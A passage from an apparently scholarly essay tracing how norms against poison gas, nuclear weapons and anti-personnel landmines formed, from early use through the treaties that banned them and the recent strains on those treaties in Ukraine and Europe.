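Their own explanation is that the 1899 rule had already set gas apart. Every use of gas was therefore a scandal and a matter for propaganda, even when the targets were soldiers, whereas bombing and submarine warfare became scandalous only when the victims were civilians or shipwreck survivors. On this view, each side could hold gas back to deter the other from using it because people already saw its use as a line that an army might choose not to cross. Scharre and Lamberth reply that treaties banned gas in both world wars, so a treaty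 can't explain the difference between the wars, although they think the 1925 protocol gave governments a clear and simple rule to coordinate on.

The two accounts are partly compatible. Fear of retaliation and gas's modest usefulness probably explain why Britain and Germany did not break the rule, but they do not explain why the rule prohibited gas and allowed firebombs. The older law better explains that distinction. Whether an army without any such law would have adopted gas as a normal weapon is a counterfactual question.

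Whatever caused the restraint at first, years of not using gas became a reason to continue not using it, as happened with nuclear weapons. When US senators debated Iraq's use of gas in the 1980s, they remarked that even Hitler had not used it. Price adds that civilians never grew used to gas as they did to bombing, so each new attack has shocked the public almost as if it were the first.

### From Iraq to the full ban

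The League of Nations disarmament conference broke up in 1934 without banning chemical weapons. After 1945 nuclear weapons and the Cold War took up most of the attention. Egypt used gas in Yemen's civil war in the 1960s. In the same decade the UN General Assembly adopted several resolutions on strengthening the Geneva Protocol, in response to American conduct in Vietnam. Nonproliferation E-Learning's *Evolution of the Norm against Chemical Weapons* calls that conduct systematic use of chemical weapons. Price, however, argues that the defoliants the United States sprayed were not chemical weapons as the law defined them, and that the country strengthened the tradition of not using lethal gas by keeping to conventional weapons and defoliants.

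Negotiators then separated germ weapons from gas, and by 1972 they had a convention banning germ weapons. The talks on gas took another twenty years, partly because the Geneva Protocol relied on the threat of retaliation. A country that protected itself by threatening to reply with gas would lose that protection if it destroyed its stocks, unless it could be sure that its rivals had destroyed theirs. Gas is easy to make in secret, so many states insisted on inspections before they would accept a wider ban, and the United States and the Soviet Union did not trust each other enough to allow them.

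Iraq's war with Iran, from 1980 to 1988, made the matter urgent. The United Nations confirmed in 1984 that Iraq was using gas, and Scharre and Lamberth report that Iran used it too. The United States introduced a draft convention the same year, although the Reagan administration, according to Price, largely played down the Iraqi attacks. Iraq denied them until the last year of the war. When its foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, defended them in July 1988, he told his audience that they were "living on a civilized continent". Iraq claimed that it was defending its homeland and that it supported the general rule against gas. It did not argue, as Germany had in 1915 and Senator Reed had in the 1920s, that gas was a humane weapon. Price and Tannenwald see this as a sign that the norm had grown stronger even though Iraq was breaking it. Their reading is fair for what governments said, but the norm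 did little to protect the people who were gassed.

In January 1989 a conference in Paris called for a new convention. As relations between Washington and Moscow improved, inspections that had been unthinkable became possible. Negotiators agreed on the text of the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992, and it entered into force on 29 April 1997.

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons completely and forbids its parties to help anyone else violate the ban. It drops the old reservations, so a party may not use chemical weapons even in retaliation. Parties must destroy their arsenals and the factories that produced them, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors to check. Eight countries declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, and on 7 July 2023 the OPCW certified that all of it had been destroyed. The convention has 193 parties.

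Syria was among the last to join the convention. It and several other Arab states had refused as long as Israel kept its suspected nuclear arsenal. In August 2013, during Syria's civil war, the first major deadly gas attack in about 25 years led the United States to threaten action, after more than 100,000 casualties from other weapons had not. Syria joined that year, but Scharre and Lamberth note that Bashar al-Assad's government used gas again afterwards. Critics asked why a death by gas should count for more than a death by shelling. In a post on the blog Duck of Minerva (2013), Price replied that he did not think gas was necessarily the more horrible way to die. He conceded that setting gas apart helps to make conventional weapons seem normal, but he still thought the taboo worth upholding.

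### The intervals

The treaty dates alone do not show how long the United States took to join or how long it took to destroy the stockpiles. They also leave out the first large war in which armies had gas but held back from using it.

| Milestone | Year | Years after Ypres (1915) |
|---|---|---|
| Main European armies hold gas but do not use it | 1939–45 | 24–30 |
| United States joins the Geneva Protocol | 1975 | 60 |
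| Last declared stocks destroyed | 2023 | 108 |

Counting from the French grenades of August 1914 adds only one year to each interval. States took a decade to agree, in 1925, not to use gas first. The most important interval is the 67 years they then took to trust each other enough to give it up, with the ban on possession in 1992. That full ban came 93 years after the declaration of 1899.

Breaches have been rare for most of that time. Watts cites a count in which armies used chemical weapons in only six of the twentieth century's hundreds of wars.

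### Tear gas in Ukraine

The most serious current allegations concern CS, a tear gas. The convention forbids riot-control agents such as CS in warfare, perhaps partly because the armies that began with tear gas in 1914 were using chlorine within a year. The OPCW confirmed in 2024 that someone had used CS in Ukraine, but it did not say who.

In November 2026 Ukraine sent the OPCW's members a 79-page report on one case, from 20 September 2024. Ukraine says a Russian drone dropped a grenade into a trench held by Ukrainian troops. Laboratories approved by the OPCW found CS, a tear gas, in samples from the scene, and investigators found a video on a pro-Russian Telegram channel of a tear-gas grenade falling on Ukrainian soldiers. It is the first investigation to link the gas to the Russian military, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops,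 AP reports* (2026). Ukraine counts about 14,000 such incidents since the invasion of 2022, of which 3,000 left soldiers needing medical care. The laboratory evidence for the one trench is strong, but the total is Ukraine's own figure.

On 25 November, officials from 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to halt its alleged use of chemical weapons, according to a Reuters report in Dunya News, *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (2026). Reuters had earlier described Western intelligence findings that Russian forces use tear gas to drive soldiers out of their trenches and shoot them in the open.

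Russia denies using illegal munitions, and its envoy dismissed the report's key evidence as a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel (Vivdych, *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*, 2026). In July 2026 Russia told the OPCW that it had found smoke grenades containing chloropicrin, a gas from the First World War, in Ukrainian positions (Rossiyskaya Gazeta, *Россия представила ОЗХО новую информацию о нарушении Украиной Конвенции о химоружии*, 2026). The United States had accused Russia in 2024 of using the same gas, an accusation the Kremlin called baseless.

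Neither government claims a right to use gas, and each has taken its complaints to the OPCW. In November Russia failed for the fourth consecutive time to win a seat on the organisation's executive council. The norm of restraint still affects what governments will admit, but if even a fraction of Ukraine's count is right, it does little to stop troops using gas at the front. The 34 countries now want the OPCW to use its own powers to identify those responsible.

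## Nuclear weapons

States had a written rule against gas before any army used it on a large scale, but they had no rule on atomic weapons when the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki on 6 and 9 August 1945. The states that own nuclear weapons have never accepted a ban on using them, yet none has used one in war in the 81 years since Nagasaki. Political scientists disagree about whether a taboo explains this or whether governments have feared the consequences.

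### The control plan of 1946

In January 1946 the UN General Assembly, in its first resolution, set up a commission to propose ways of eliminating atomic weapons. On 14 June Bernard Baruch, President Truman's delegate, presented the American plan. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic work, starting with the uranium mines, and would inspect the rest. No state could veto the punishment of a violator. Once this system was running, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

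Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which states would ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months before settling the controls. His plan would have required the United States to give up its monopoly for a promise it could not check, and Baruch's would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory to inspectors while only the Americans knew how to build a bomb. In December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it went no further without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Stalin had ordered a crash programme within weeks of Hiroshima, so he would probably have rejected any plan that stopped it.

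### Korea and later crises

Many American leaders in the 1950s expected nuclear weapons to become ordinary. In 1956, Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicted that the world would accept their use as soon as people "could lay their hands upon them" (Nina Tannenwald, *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, 2005).

By then the United States had already fought a war in which it might have used nuclear weapons. In late November 1950 Chinese troops drove the American-led forces back through North Korea. On 30 November Truman told reporters that there had "always been active consideration" of using the bomb, and British prime minister Clement Attlee flew to Washington in alarm. Pauly (2010) recounts the episode in *Containing the Atom*. China and North Korea had no nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union had barely begun to build them, so fear of retaliation in kind was weaker than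 in any later crisis with Moscow. But the Americans also had practical reasons to hold back. They had about 300 bombs, which planners wanted to keep for a war with the Soviet Union, and Korea offered few targets that ordinary bombers could not destroy.

Dwight Eisenhower, who succeeded Truman in January 1953, was more willing to use the bomb. That March he and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that they would somehow have to destroy "the tabu which surrounds the use of atomic weapons". Their agreement is good evidence that an inhibition existed nearly eight years after Hiroshima, and that they did not share it and saw it as an obstacle.

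According to *Nuclear Shibboleths*, a review of the debate by Goddard and Larkin (2025), Tannenwald argues that the expected public reaction at home and abroad held Eisenhower back from using nuclear weapons in Korea. But the armistice of July 1953 came before he had to decide, so Korea is weaker evidence for her argument than a refusal in the middle of a losing battle would be.

The most dangerous Cold War crises are less useful for testing a taboo, because the Soviet Union could by then retaliate, which was reason enough for caution. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, advisers gave President Kennedy a four-phase escalation plan whose last phase involved general nuclear war, and he faced that prospect again over Cuba a year later.

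Wars against countries without nuclear weapons are a better test of the norm. In early 1968 General William Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, began preparing to move nuclear weapons there in case the base at Khe Sanh was about to fall. President Lyndon Johnson stopped him. Before the Gulf War of 1991, Colin Powell, then the most senior American military officer, had his staff study nuclear strikes on Iraqi troops. They found that seriously damaging a single division spread across the desert would take a considerable number of small weapons. Johnson and President George H. W. Bush both had military and diplomatic reasons to refrain as well as moral ones, and it is hard to tell from the record how much each mattered.

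### How the taboo grew

Tannenwald defines the nuclear taboo as a de facto prohibition on using nuclear weapons first. She holds that the taboo consists of people's belief that using them is wrong, and that non-use alone does not prove it exists. She looks for evidence in how leaders talk, in treaties, and in policy changes such as the removal of nuclear weapons from the American army and marines. She concedes that the taboo is odd because states may own the weapons and openly prepare to use them.

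In her account the taboo grew largely against the wishes of the United States, which opposed every effort to ban the use of nuclear weapons because it relied on them for its security. Pressure for a ban came from a worldwide protest movement, from states without the weapons and from the United Nations. The Soviet Union joined in for its own reasons, promoting the Stockholm Appeal of 1950, a petition for an absolute ban, while building its own nuclear arsenal. In 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific poisoned the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and opposition to testing spread around the world. In 1961 the General Assembly declared, by 55 votes to 20, that any state using nuclear weapons would commit a crime against mankind. The United States and Britain voted against.

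Tannenwald describes a long contest between two moral views. The older military view is that a weapon is neutral and what matters is how an army uses it. Eisenhower took this position in 1955, when he said he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons against military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet". The other view is that nuclear weapons should never be used, however small the bomb or remote the target. In September 1964 Johnson told a crowd in Detroit that there was "no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon", and that no nation had used one for "19 peril-filled years". His opponent in that year's election, Barry Goldwater, had spoken loosely about battlefield nuclear weapons, so Johnson evidently thought the second view would win votes.

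If Johnson's speech marks the arrival of the taboo, the taboo took about two decades to form. The date is uncertain, since leaders were using the word "taboo" by the early 1950s and General Westmoreland was still planning for nuclear use in 1968. But the nuclear stalemate between the superpowers became a factor only in the 1960s, after a tentative taboo had begun to form. The stalemate therefore can't have started the taboo, which supports Tannenwald on that point.

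### Treaties around the weapon

The partial test ban of August 1963 was the first treaty to limit nuclear weapons worldwide. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. They left underground tests legal because they could not agree on inspections. The Americans wanted at least seven a year, and the Soviet Union offered at most three. France and China did not join. The treaty dealt with fallout from testing but did not restrict the use of nuclear weapons in war.

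The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 forbids nearly all states to acquire nuclear weapons. Five (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep theirs for the time being, in return for a promise to pursue disarmament. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined and now have nuclear weapons, as does North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003. The nuclear powers have also promised not to use the weapons against non-nuclear members of the NPT, though these promises are political declarations with exceptions. Tannenwald thinks that such agreements, together with treaties that keep whole regions free of nuclear weapons, mean that a government would have to defend a decision to use one in more places. The NPT has probably also helped by limiting the number of states with nuclear weapons, which is nine today. Scharre and Lamberth argue that restraint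 is easier when fewer states have to cooperate.

In 1996 the International Court of Justice gave an inconclusive opinion on the use of nuclear weapons. The judges agreed unanimously that the law of war applies to them, and Watts notes that they rejected the argument that the weapons were too new for the older rules to cover. They split seven to seven on the main conclusion, that use would "generally" be unlawful with a possible exception for a state fighting for survival, and the president's casting vote decided it. Tannenwald adds that some uses, such as against warships at sea or troops in an isolated place, might not break the law of war.

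Governments and campaigners who wanted a clear prohibition then negotiated one without the nuclear-armed states, which stayed away. A UN conference adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in July 2017, with 122 votes in favour and only the Netherlands against. Because the conference decided by vote, no single state could block the text. No nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty. South Africa has joined, but it had dismantled its six bombs a generation earlier.

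| Milestone | Year | Years after first use (1945) |
|---|---|---|
| American control plan fails | 1946 | 1 |
| General Assembly condemns any use | 1961 | 16 |
| Partial test ban | 1963 | 18 |
| Johnson rejects the idea of a conventional nuclear weapon | 1964 | 19 |
| Non-proliferation treaty opens for signature | 1968 | 23 |
| Full ban adopted | 2017 | 72 |
| Full ban in force | 2021 | 76 |
| A nuclear-armed state accepts a full ban | none so far | at least 81 |

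Gas and nuclear weapons reached a full ban after similar intervals, 77 years from large-scale use for gas and 72 for nuclear weapons, but the two bans are hardly comparable. The gas ban came once the two largest owners were willing to destroy their stocks, while states without nuclear weapons adopted the nuclear ban without waiting for the owners. In practice, armies kept using gas after both the 1899 declaration and the 1925 protocol, but nuclear restraint began decades before anyone wrote a rule against use.

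### Deterrence, prudence or taboo

The rival explanation is that governments have refrained out of self-interest. A state that attacks another nuclear power risks destruction. A state that attacks a country without nuclear weapons may still provoke that country's nuclear-armed ally, or make it easier for others to use the weapons later. Nuclear weapons are also often poorly suited to the military task, as Powell's staff found. On this view, governments follow a sensible tradition that they would drop if it stopped serving their interests. Some scholars accept that past restraint influences leaders but do not call it a taboo. In *Containing the Atom*, Pauly describes a tradition of non-use that officials such as Paul Nitze helped to build while they continued to threaten nuclear retaliation. He considers this tradition arguably less constraining than a universal taboo.

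Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, calls the account based on deterrence "either wrong or incomplete", though she accepts that luck may have played a part. Deterrence cannot easily explain why the United States did not use nuclear weapons in Korea, Vietnam or the Gulf, where it faced little or no danger of nuclear retaliation by its enemy. Those who attribute this restraint to prudence answer that the other drawbacks of using the weapons were enough to prevent it. They also have a good explanation for why the line falls between nuclear weapons and all others, which is that both sides in an escalating war can recognise it as the clearest place to stop without negotiating. Tannenwald replies that the line looks natural only in hindsight, because governments had to draw it and small battlefield warheads kept threatening to blur it.

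The two accounts are hard to test against each other because each reinforces the other. A leader who fears setting a precedent by using nuclear weapons is being prudent, but use would set a precedent only because earlier leaders refrained. Goddard and Larkin also object that scholars treat two kinds of deterrence as one. In the first, leaders are cautious because nuclear war would do so much damage. In the second, they hold back only if they believe the enemy would retaliate. Accurate, low-yield warheads make nuclear use more likely if leaders are restrained by the damage, but may strengthen restraint if it depends on believable retaliation, because a threat to use such warheads is easier to believe.

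### What the public would accept

Since 2013, researchers have used survey experiments to test whether ordinary people hold the nuclear taboo. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) asked Americans whether the United States should use conventional or nuclear weapons to destroy a hypothetical al-Qaeda laboratory that was trying to build a nuclear bomb. The experiment randomly varied each weapon's chance of success. When the two were equally effective, roughly a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear strike. When the nuclear strike was twice as likely to work, about half did. Those who opposed it seemed mostly to fear that other states would later use nuclear weapons against America or its allies. *Atomic Aversion* concluded that the public's aversion to using nuclear weapons was weak and had few of the features of a taboo.

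In July 2015, Sagan and Valentino put a version of Truman's choice to a representative sample of Americans, as described in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017). Respondents read an invented news story in which Iran attacks an American warship and Congress declares war. The president can send troops to march on Tehran and lose 20,000 American lives, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to try to end the war. Sixty per cent would approve of a strike that killed 2 million Iranian civilians, according to Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017). About the same share approved of a strike that killed 100,000, as The Harvard Crimson (2017) reported from a talk by Sagan. Yet only 46 per cent of Americans in a 2015 poll still thought that bombing Japan had been right, whereas 85 per cent approved in August 1945. People evidently judge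 a past bombing more harshly than one that would spare their own soldiers now.

The 60 per cent figure measures approval, which includes people who would accept a president's decision without having chosen it themselves. In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026) gave 2,957 Americans the same Iran story in autumn 2024 and asked which option they preferred, varying the number of American soldiers the ground war would kill. Across all versions, 31.6 per cent preferred a strike that killed 100,000 civilians. The share was 13.8 per cent when the story mentioned no American deaths and 50 per cent when it predicted 40,000. For a strike that killed 2 million, the share rose from 14.8 to only 35.9 per cent.

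These respondents were online volunteers balanced by party and sex, so the results are not directly comparable with those of 2017. Most people in nearly every version still chose to go on fighting without the bomb. But support for a strike rose steadily with American losses, which the researchers read as evidence against a taboo, since a true taboo should not weaken so steadily. They also found that support rose when they offered the 100,000-death option to people who had first seen only the one that killed 2 million, because it looked moderate by comparison.

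Other researchers have found more restraint. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery reran the 2013 experiment with added questions about law and ethics and, according to Goddard and Larkin, found that norms against targeting civilians significantly constrained opinion. In a 2025 study, Sagan and Valentino gave people arguments for and against nuclear use together, as they would hear them in a real crisis. *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, a page from CISAC, Stanford's arms-control centre, reports that the warning about precedent lowered support even after a counter-argument, while legal and moral appeals had much less effect. Herzog's *Rethinking the Deterrence-Disarmament Dichotomy* (2026) notes that studies find the same Western publics supporting nuclear strikes and wanting to abolish nuclear weapons, which suggests that answers depend a good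 deal on the question.

### From the public to the leaders

The surveys seriously weaken one part of Tannenwald's account. She holds that some leaders refrain from using nuclear weapons because they expect the public to be appalled, but Sagan and Valentino's results suggest that an American president who used them to save troops might well have majority support at home. Public opinion may therefore be an unreliable safeguard.

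Surveys reveal much less about what leaders believe. Respondents answer in minutes, without hearing from allies or bearing responsibility for the consequences. A president has advisers, some knowledge of what the weapons do, and a historical reputation to consider. In the United States the president alone can order a launch, so restraint depends far more on that person's convictions than on average opinion. The best available substitute for observing leaders in a crisis is to observe officials in a simulated one. Pauly later studied the records of Cold War war games and found that participants worried about both retaliation and being seen as warmongers. War games are also artificial, but the players were the sort of people who would advise a president.

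Foreign opinion may also matter more than the surveys of Americans imply. Schwartz (2024) quotes an American assessment from early in the Cold War that predicted the American public would rally behind a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, but that more people abroad, especially in Western Europe, would doubt that the war was just. Attlee's flight to Washington in 1950 fits that prediction. But allied publics may share some of the American public's willingness to use nuclear weapons. Goddard and Larkin report that Sagan, Valentino and Janina Dill found similar attitudes in Britain, France and Israel.

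### Threats since 2022

Since invading Ukraine in February 2022, Vladimir Putin has repeatedly hinted at nuclear use to deter Western support for Kyiv, warning that Russia would use the weapons to protect "the existence of the Russian state, our sovereignty and independence". In November 2024 Russia also loosened its published conditions for using them. Tannenwald's taboo was supposed to have made such threats illegitimate, so their return is evidence that it has weakened, at least in what governments are willing to say.

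Russia nevertheless did not use a nuclear weapon when its army retreated from the Kharkiv region and the city of Kherson in autumn 2022. The United States had warned of catastrophic consequences, and China's leader, Xi Jinping, had publicly opposed the use or threat of nuclear weapons. That November the G20 governments, including Russia's, declared in Bali that "the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons is inadmissible". Both theories are consistent with this episode. The diplomatic protest does show that some states outside the West, including ones whose support Russia needed, still defend a norm against nuclear use.

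Nuclear-armed states have otherwise limited themselves mainly through unilateral promises and informal pledges, such as Joe Biden and Xi Jinping's 2024 commitment to keep people in control of any decision to launch. Almost all of these states are modernising their arsenals. Goddard and Larkin think that precise low-yield warheads could do more to change the norm than open threats, because a government could defend using such warheads in terms of the law of war, as a way to destroy a target while sparing nearby civilians.

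## Landmines

The states that voted for the nuclear ban in 2017 followed a method that a group of small and middle-sized countries had developed for landmines twenty years earlier. An anti-personnel mine is a small charge that explodes when a person steps on it or touches a trip-wire. The simplest cost about three dollars, and a mine can stay active for decades after the army that laid it has left. Armies had used mines for well over a century before governments banned them in 1997, but the treaty took only eleven months to negotiate. In 2025 five of its members decided to leave so that they could have mines again.

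### From buried shells to mines dropped from aircraft

In May 1862, during the American Civil War, Confederate troops retreating from Yorktown, Virginia, buried artillery shells in the roads and set them to explode underfoot. The idea came from Brigadier General Gabriel Rains. The Union commander, George McClellan, called it murderous and barbarous and made Confederate prisoners dig the shells up. Rains's superior, James Longstreet, told him to stop. The Confederate secretary of war then ruled that troops might mine a road to delay a pursuer or a parapet to stop an assault, but not merely to kill a few of the enemy. The ruling set a kind of restraint norm only weeks after the first use, but it allowed most of the uses an army would want, and Confederate forces kept laying mines.

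The first treaty rule on mines applied only at sea. As Petrova (2025) notes in *Humanitarian Arms Control I*, a unit of an online disarmament course, the 1907 Hague conference sought to protect merchant ships and fishermen by banning unanchored contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour. Armies on land had no treaty rule on mines until 1980, 73 years later.

During the Second World War armies laid mines by the million. They used anti-personnel mines mostly to stop enemy engineers from removing anti-tank mines, and also to slow infantry or steer it into the path of guns. In the late 1960s American aircraft scattered small mines over the supply trails of Laos and Vietnam. A pilot scattering thousands of mines could not mark their positions on a map, as soldiers burying them could.

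The civil wars of the 1970s and 1980s in Cambodia, Angola, Mozambique and Afghanistan were fought largely by forces that kept poor maps of their minefields or none, and the mines kept killing people after the fighting stopped. More than 300,000 Cambodian refugees returned from camps in Thailand in 1992 and 1993, many of them to farmland that the warring factions had mined. Estimates from the 1990s put the worldwide toll at about 26,000 people a year, about half of them children. That figure was rough, as was the Nobel committee's 1997 statement that probably more than 100 million mines lay in the ground.

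### The weak rule of 1980

Governments already had a rule on landmines when most of this harm occurred. Protocol II of the CCW, adopted in 1980, restricted mines scattered from a distance unless the army could record where they fell or the mines had a mechanism to make them harmless. Its rules for mines laid by hand were much weaker, and it did not limit production or sales. It also applied only to wars between states and certain wars of national liberation, so it did not cover the civil wars where most mine-laying took place.

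Much of this weakness came from how many countries had mines. Only Britain had stood to lose much from the ban on expanding bullets, but by 1980 nearly every army had mines, and more than fifty countries produced them at one time or another. Almost every government at the talks would have had to give something up under a ban, and the consensus rule let any one of them block it. The major powers had already kept bans on particular weapons out of the Additional Protocols.

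### The campaign and the CCW review

In October 1992 six organisations that treated the wounded, cleared mines or documented abuses in war founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL). They had found that mines could not be cleared as fast as they were laid, because a mine was cheap to lay and expensive to remove. The campaign's coordinator, Jody Williams, argued that "the landmine cannot tell the difference between a soldier or a civilian" and that it remained dangerous after a war ended. Her argument linked mines to the existing rule against indiscriminate weapons.

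Governments responded one at a time. The United States stopped exporting anti-personnel mines the same month. The Red Cross called for a worldwide ban in February 1994, and the UN secretary-general did the same that September. In March 1995 Belgium, which had been a large producer, became the first country to ban the mines under domestic law.

The campaign also persuaded France to request a review conference of the CCW, which opened in autumn 1995. The conference soon agreed a protocol on blinding lasers but could not agree on mines, and it took two more sessions to finish an amended Protocol II in May 1996. It covered civil wars, banned mines that detectors could not find, and tightened the rules on marking and recording minefields. Scattered mines had to destroy or disable themselves. At least nine in ten had to self-destruct within thirty days, and no more than one in a thousand could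 still work after 120 days. States could defer some of these requirements for nine years.

This improved on the 1980 rules, but it suited armies that could afford modern mines and let everyone keep using landmines. The campaign wanted a ban, and by then so did several governments.

### Leaving the consensus forum

Canada had announced in April 1996, before the review ended, that it would host a meeting on what to do outside the CCW. Fifty states and 24 observers came to Ottawa that October. The foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, closed the meeting by inviting governments to return in fourteen months to sign a finished treaty, according to Global Rift's newsletter article *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Governments had not agreed on a draft, and none of the largest military powers supported him.

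Moving the negotiations from the CCW to the Ottawa process worked mainly because governments that opposed a ban could no longer block it and could only stay away. To take a full part in the final negotiation, governments first had to endorse the aim of a total ban, and nearly a hundred did so in Brussels in June 1997. Delegates therefore argued about the terms of a ban rather than whether to have one. When they met in Oslo in September, the rules allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority if consensus failed.

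The rest of the explanation is organisation and some chance. A core group of countries, including Austria, Belgium, Canada, Norway, Mexico and South Africa, ran the process and held regional conferences to win over mined countries in Africa and Asia. In May 1997, 25 African governments committed themselves to signing. Campaigners and mine survivors attended the meetings and lobbied delegates. Axworthy's deadline also helped by leaving governments little time to reopen settled points. By chance, elections in Britain and France in the spring of 1997 brought in governments friendlier to a ban. Diana, Princess of Wales, who had walked through a minefield in Angola that January, died the day before the Oslo conference opened, when the subject was already in the news.

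The United States joined the talks late and asked for an exception for Korea, a delay of nine years, permission to keep the anti-personnel mines it packed together with anti-tank mines, and an easier way to withdraw. It could have held out for these under the consensus rule, but the other delegations in Oslo refused, and it gave up. They adopted the treaty the next day, 18 September 1997, without the United States, Russia or China. In December, 122 countries signed it in Ottawa, and it entered into force on 1 March 1999, six months after the fortieth ratification.

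Treaty members may not "under any circumstances" use, make, keep or transfer anti-personnel mines. They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear their minefields within ten, although they can ask for more time to clear them. The main concession to armies was to exempt mines meant for vehicles, including those with devices that explode when someone tampers with them. The treaty also exempts mines that a soldier sets off by remote control. It has no inspectors, so the campaign monitors compliance through an annual report, *Landmine Monitor*.

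The treaty bypassed the great powers and does not bind them. Egypt and Iran still object that governments negotiated it outside the United Nations. But the approach worked better than it did for the nuclear ban of 2017, because many countries that had landmines joined. Members include Belgium, Bulgaria, France, Italy and the United Kingdom, all once large producers. Norway used the same method for cluster munitions in 2007.

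### Price's explanation

Richard Price's 1998 article *Reversing the Gun Sights* describes how private groups changed government policy on landmines. The campaign drew attention to mines by collecting and publishing facts about their victims, which few governments had done. It built a network that extended into foreign ministries, and it linked the new rule against mines to the existing rule against indiscriminate weapons and to the stigma attached to poison gas. It also made governments justify themselves in public.

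Petrova gives most weight to this last technique, which shifted the burden of proof. In the 1970s anyone who wanted to restrict mines had to show that they were unlawful. By the mid-1990s governments that wanted to keep mines had to show that they did no serious humanitarian harm and were indispensable to defense, which is much harder to show than that they are useful. In 1996 the Red Cross argued that mines' "limited military utility" was far outweighed by their effects on civilians.

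This explains why governments singled out mines among many deadly weapons. It explains less well why they did so in 1997, when few European governments expected to fight a land war on their own soil. Petrova points to the end of the Cold War, which made governments feel safer and let smaller states act without their larger allies. The two explanations are compatible but imply different things about how long the norm would last. If the campaign had persuaded governments that mines were unacceptable, they should have kept to the ban when danger returned. If they had mainly given up something they did not expect to need, some of them would want it back. The states with the most to fear had hesitated from the start. Finland and Poland, the last members of the European Union to join, did so only in 2012.

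### The intervals

| Milestone for landmines | Year | Years after first use (1862) | Years after mass use (1939) | Years after the campaign began (1992) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rule (CCW Protocol II) adopted | 1980 | 118 | 41 | 12 before |
| Amended Protocol II adopted | 1996 | 134 | 57 | 4 |
| Full ban adopted | 1997 | 135 | 58 | 5 |
| Full ban in force | 1999 | 137 | 60 | 7 |
| First withdrawals take effect | 2025 | 163 | 86 | 33 |

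Mass use of landmines has no clear starting date like the gas attack at Ypres. Counting from the end of the Second World War would reduce the landmine figure in the second column by six years. Either way, the full ban took between 50 and 60 years, compared with 77 for gas and 72 for nuclear weapons. Landmines look exceptionally quick only in the last column.

That column may be misleading. Sweden and other states pressed for bans on particular weapons in the 1970s and got Protocol II. If the campaign started with their effort, the full ban took more than twenty years. The five years from 1992 measure how fast a well-run campaign succeeded once conditions were favourable.

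### What changed after the treaty

Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) reports that 94 members had finished destroying their stocks by late 2025, more than 55 million mines in all. It still listed 12 countries as producers, but probably only four were actively making or developing mines. The number of states with land contaminated by anti-personnel mines fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 by 2024. Croatia declared its clearance complete in March 2026.

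The norm also reached some states that had not joined the treaty. Trade in anti-personnel mines practically stopped in the mid-1990s. The United States kept its export ban until 2024, made no new mines, and is known to have used only one, in Afghanistan in 2002. Most non-members say they share the treaty's humanitarian aims but have special security needs. India, South Korea and Cuba were among those that gave such explanations at the UN General Assembly's annual vote on the treaty in 2024. In that vote, 173 states were in favor, 31 more than in 1997, and only Russia voted against.

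It is hard to say how much of this restraint the treaty caused. The United States had stopped exports five years before the treaty, and after 1999 it mostly fought wars in which it had little need for minefields. Other non-members have ignored the norm. Myanmar's army has used anti-personnel mines every year since monitoring began, and Russia has used them on a very large scale in Ukraine since 2022. Members have broken the rules as well. Greece missed its 2008 deadline for destroying its stocks, Ukraine missed its 2010 deadline, and both still had mines in 2025. In July 2025 Thailand accused Cambodia, another member and one of the most heavily mined countries in the world, of laying new mines along their border, which Cambodia denied.

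Mines and leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, and about 84 per cent were civilians, according to *Landmine Monitor 2026*. *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, lists 1,891 casualties in Myanmar, the most of any country, and 1,602 in Syria. Syria's total was up from 1,015 a year before, as people returned home after the fall of the Assad government. The worldwide total rose by 650, so Syria accounts for about nine-tenths of the increase.

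These figures do not measure the effect of the European withdrawals, the first of which took effect only on 27 December 2025. They also cannot safely be compared with the 1990s figure of 26,000 a year, because that was an estimate and the *Monitor* counts only the casualties it can record. A better sign of trouble is the number of people hit by factory-made anti-personnel mines, which tripled between 2020 and 2024 to 1,540. Most of the mines that hurt people are now improvised, often by armed groups that were never party to any treaty.

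### The withdrawals

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the treaty. They said the military threat to NATO countries bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly, and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland's prime minister announced the same intention two weeks later, although he said Finland faced no immediate military threat. The treaty lets a member leave six months after it gives notice, as long as it isn't at war by then. The three Baltic states left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. The treaty had 162 parties by November 2026, including three new members, Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga.

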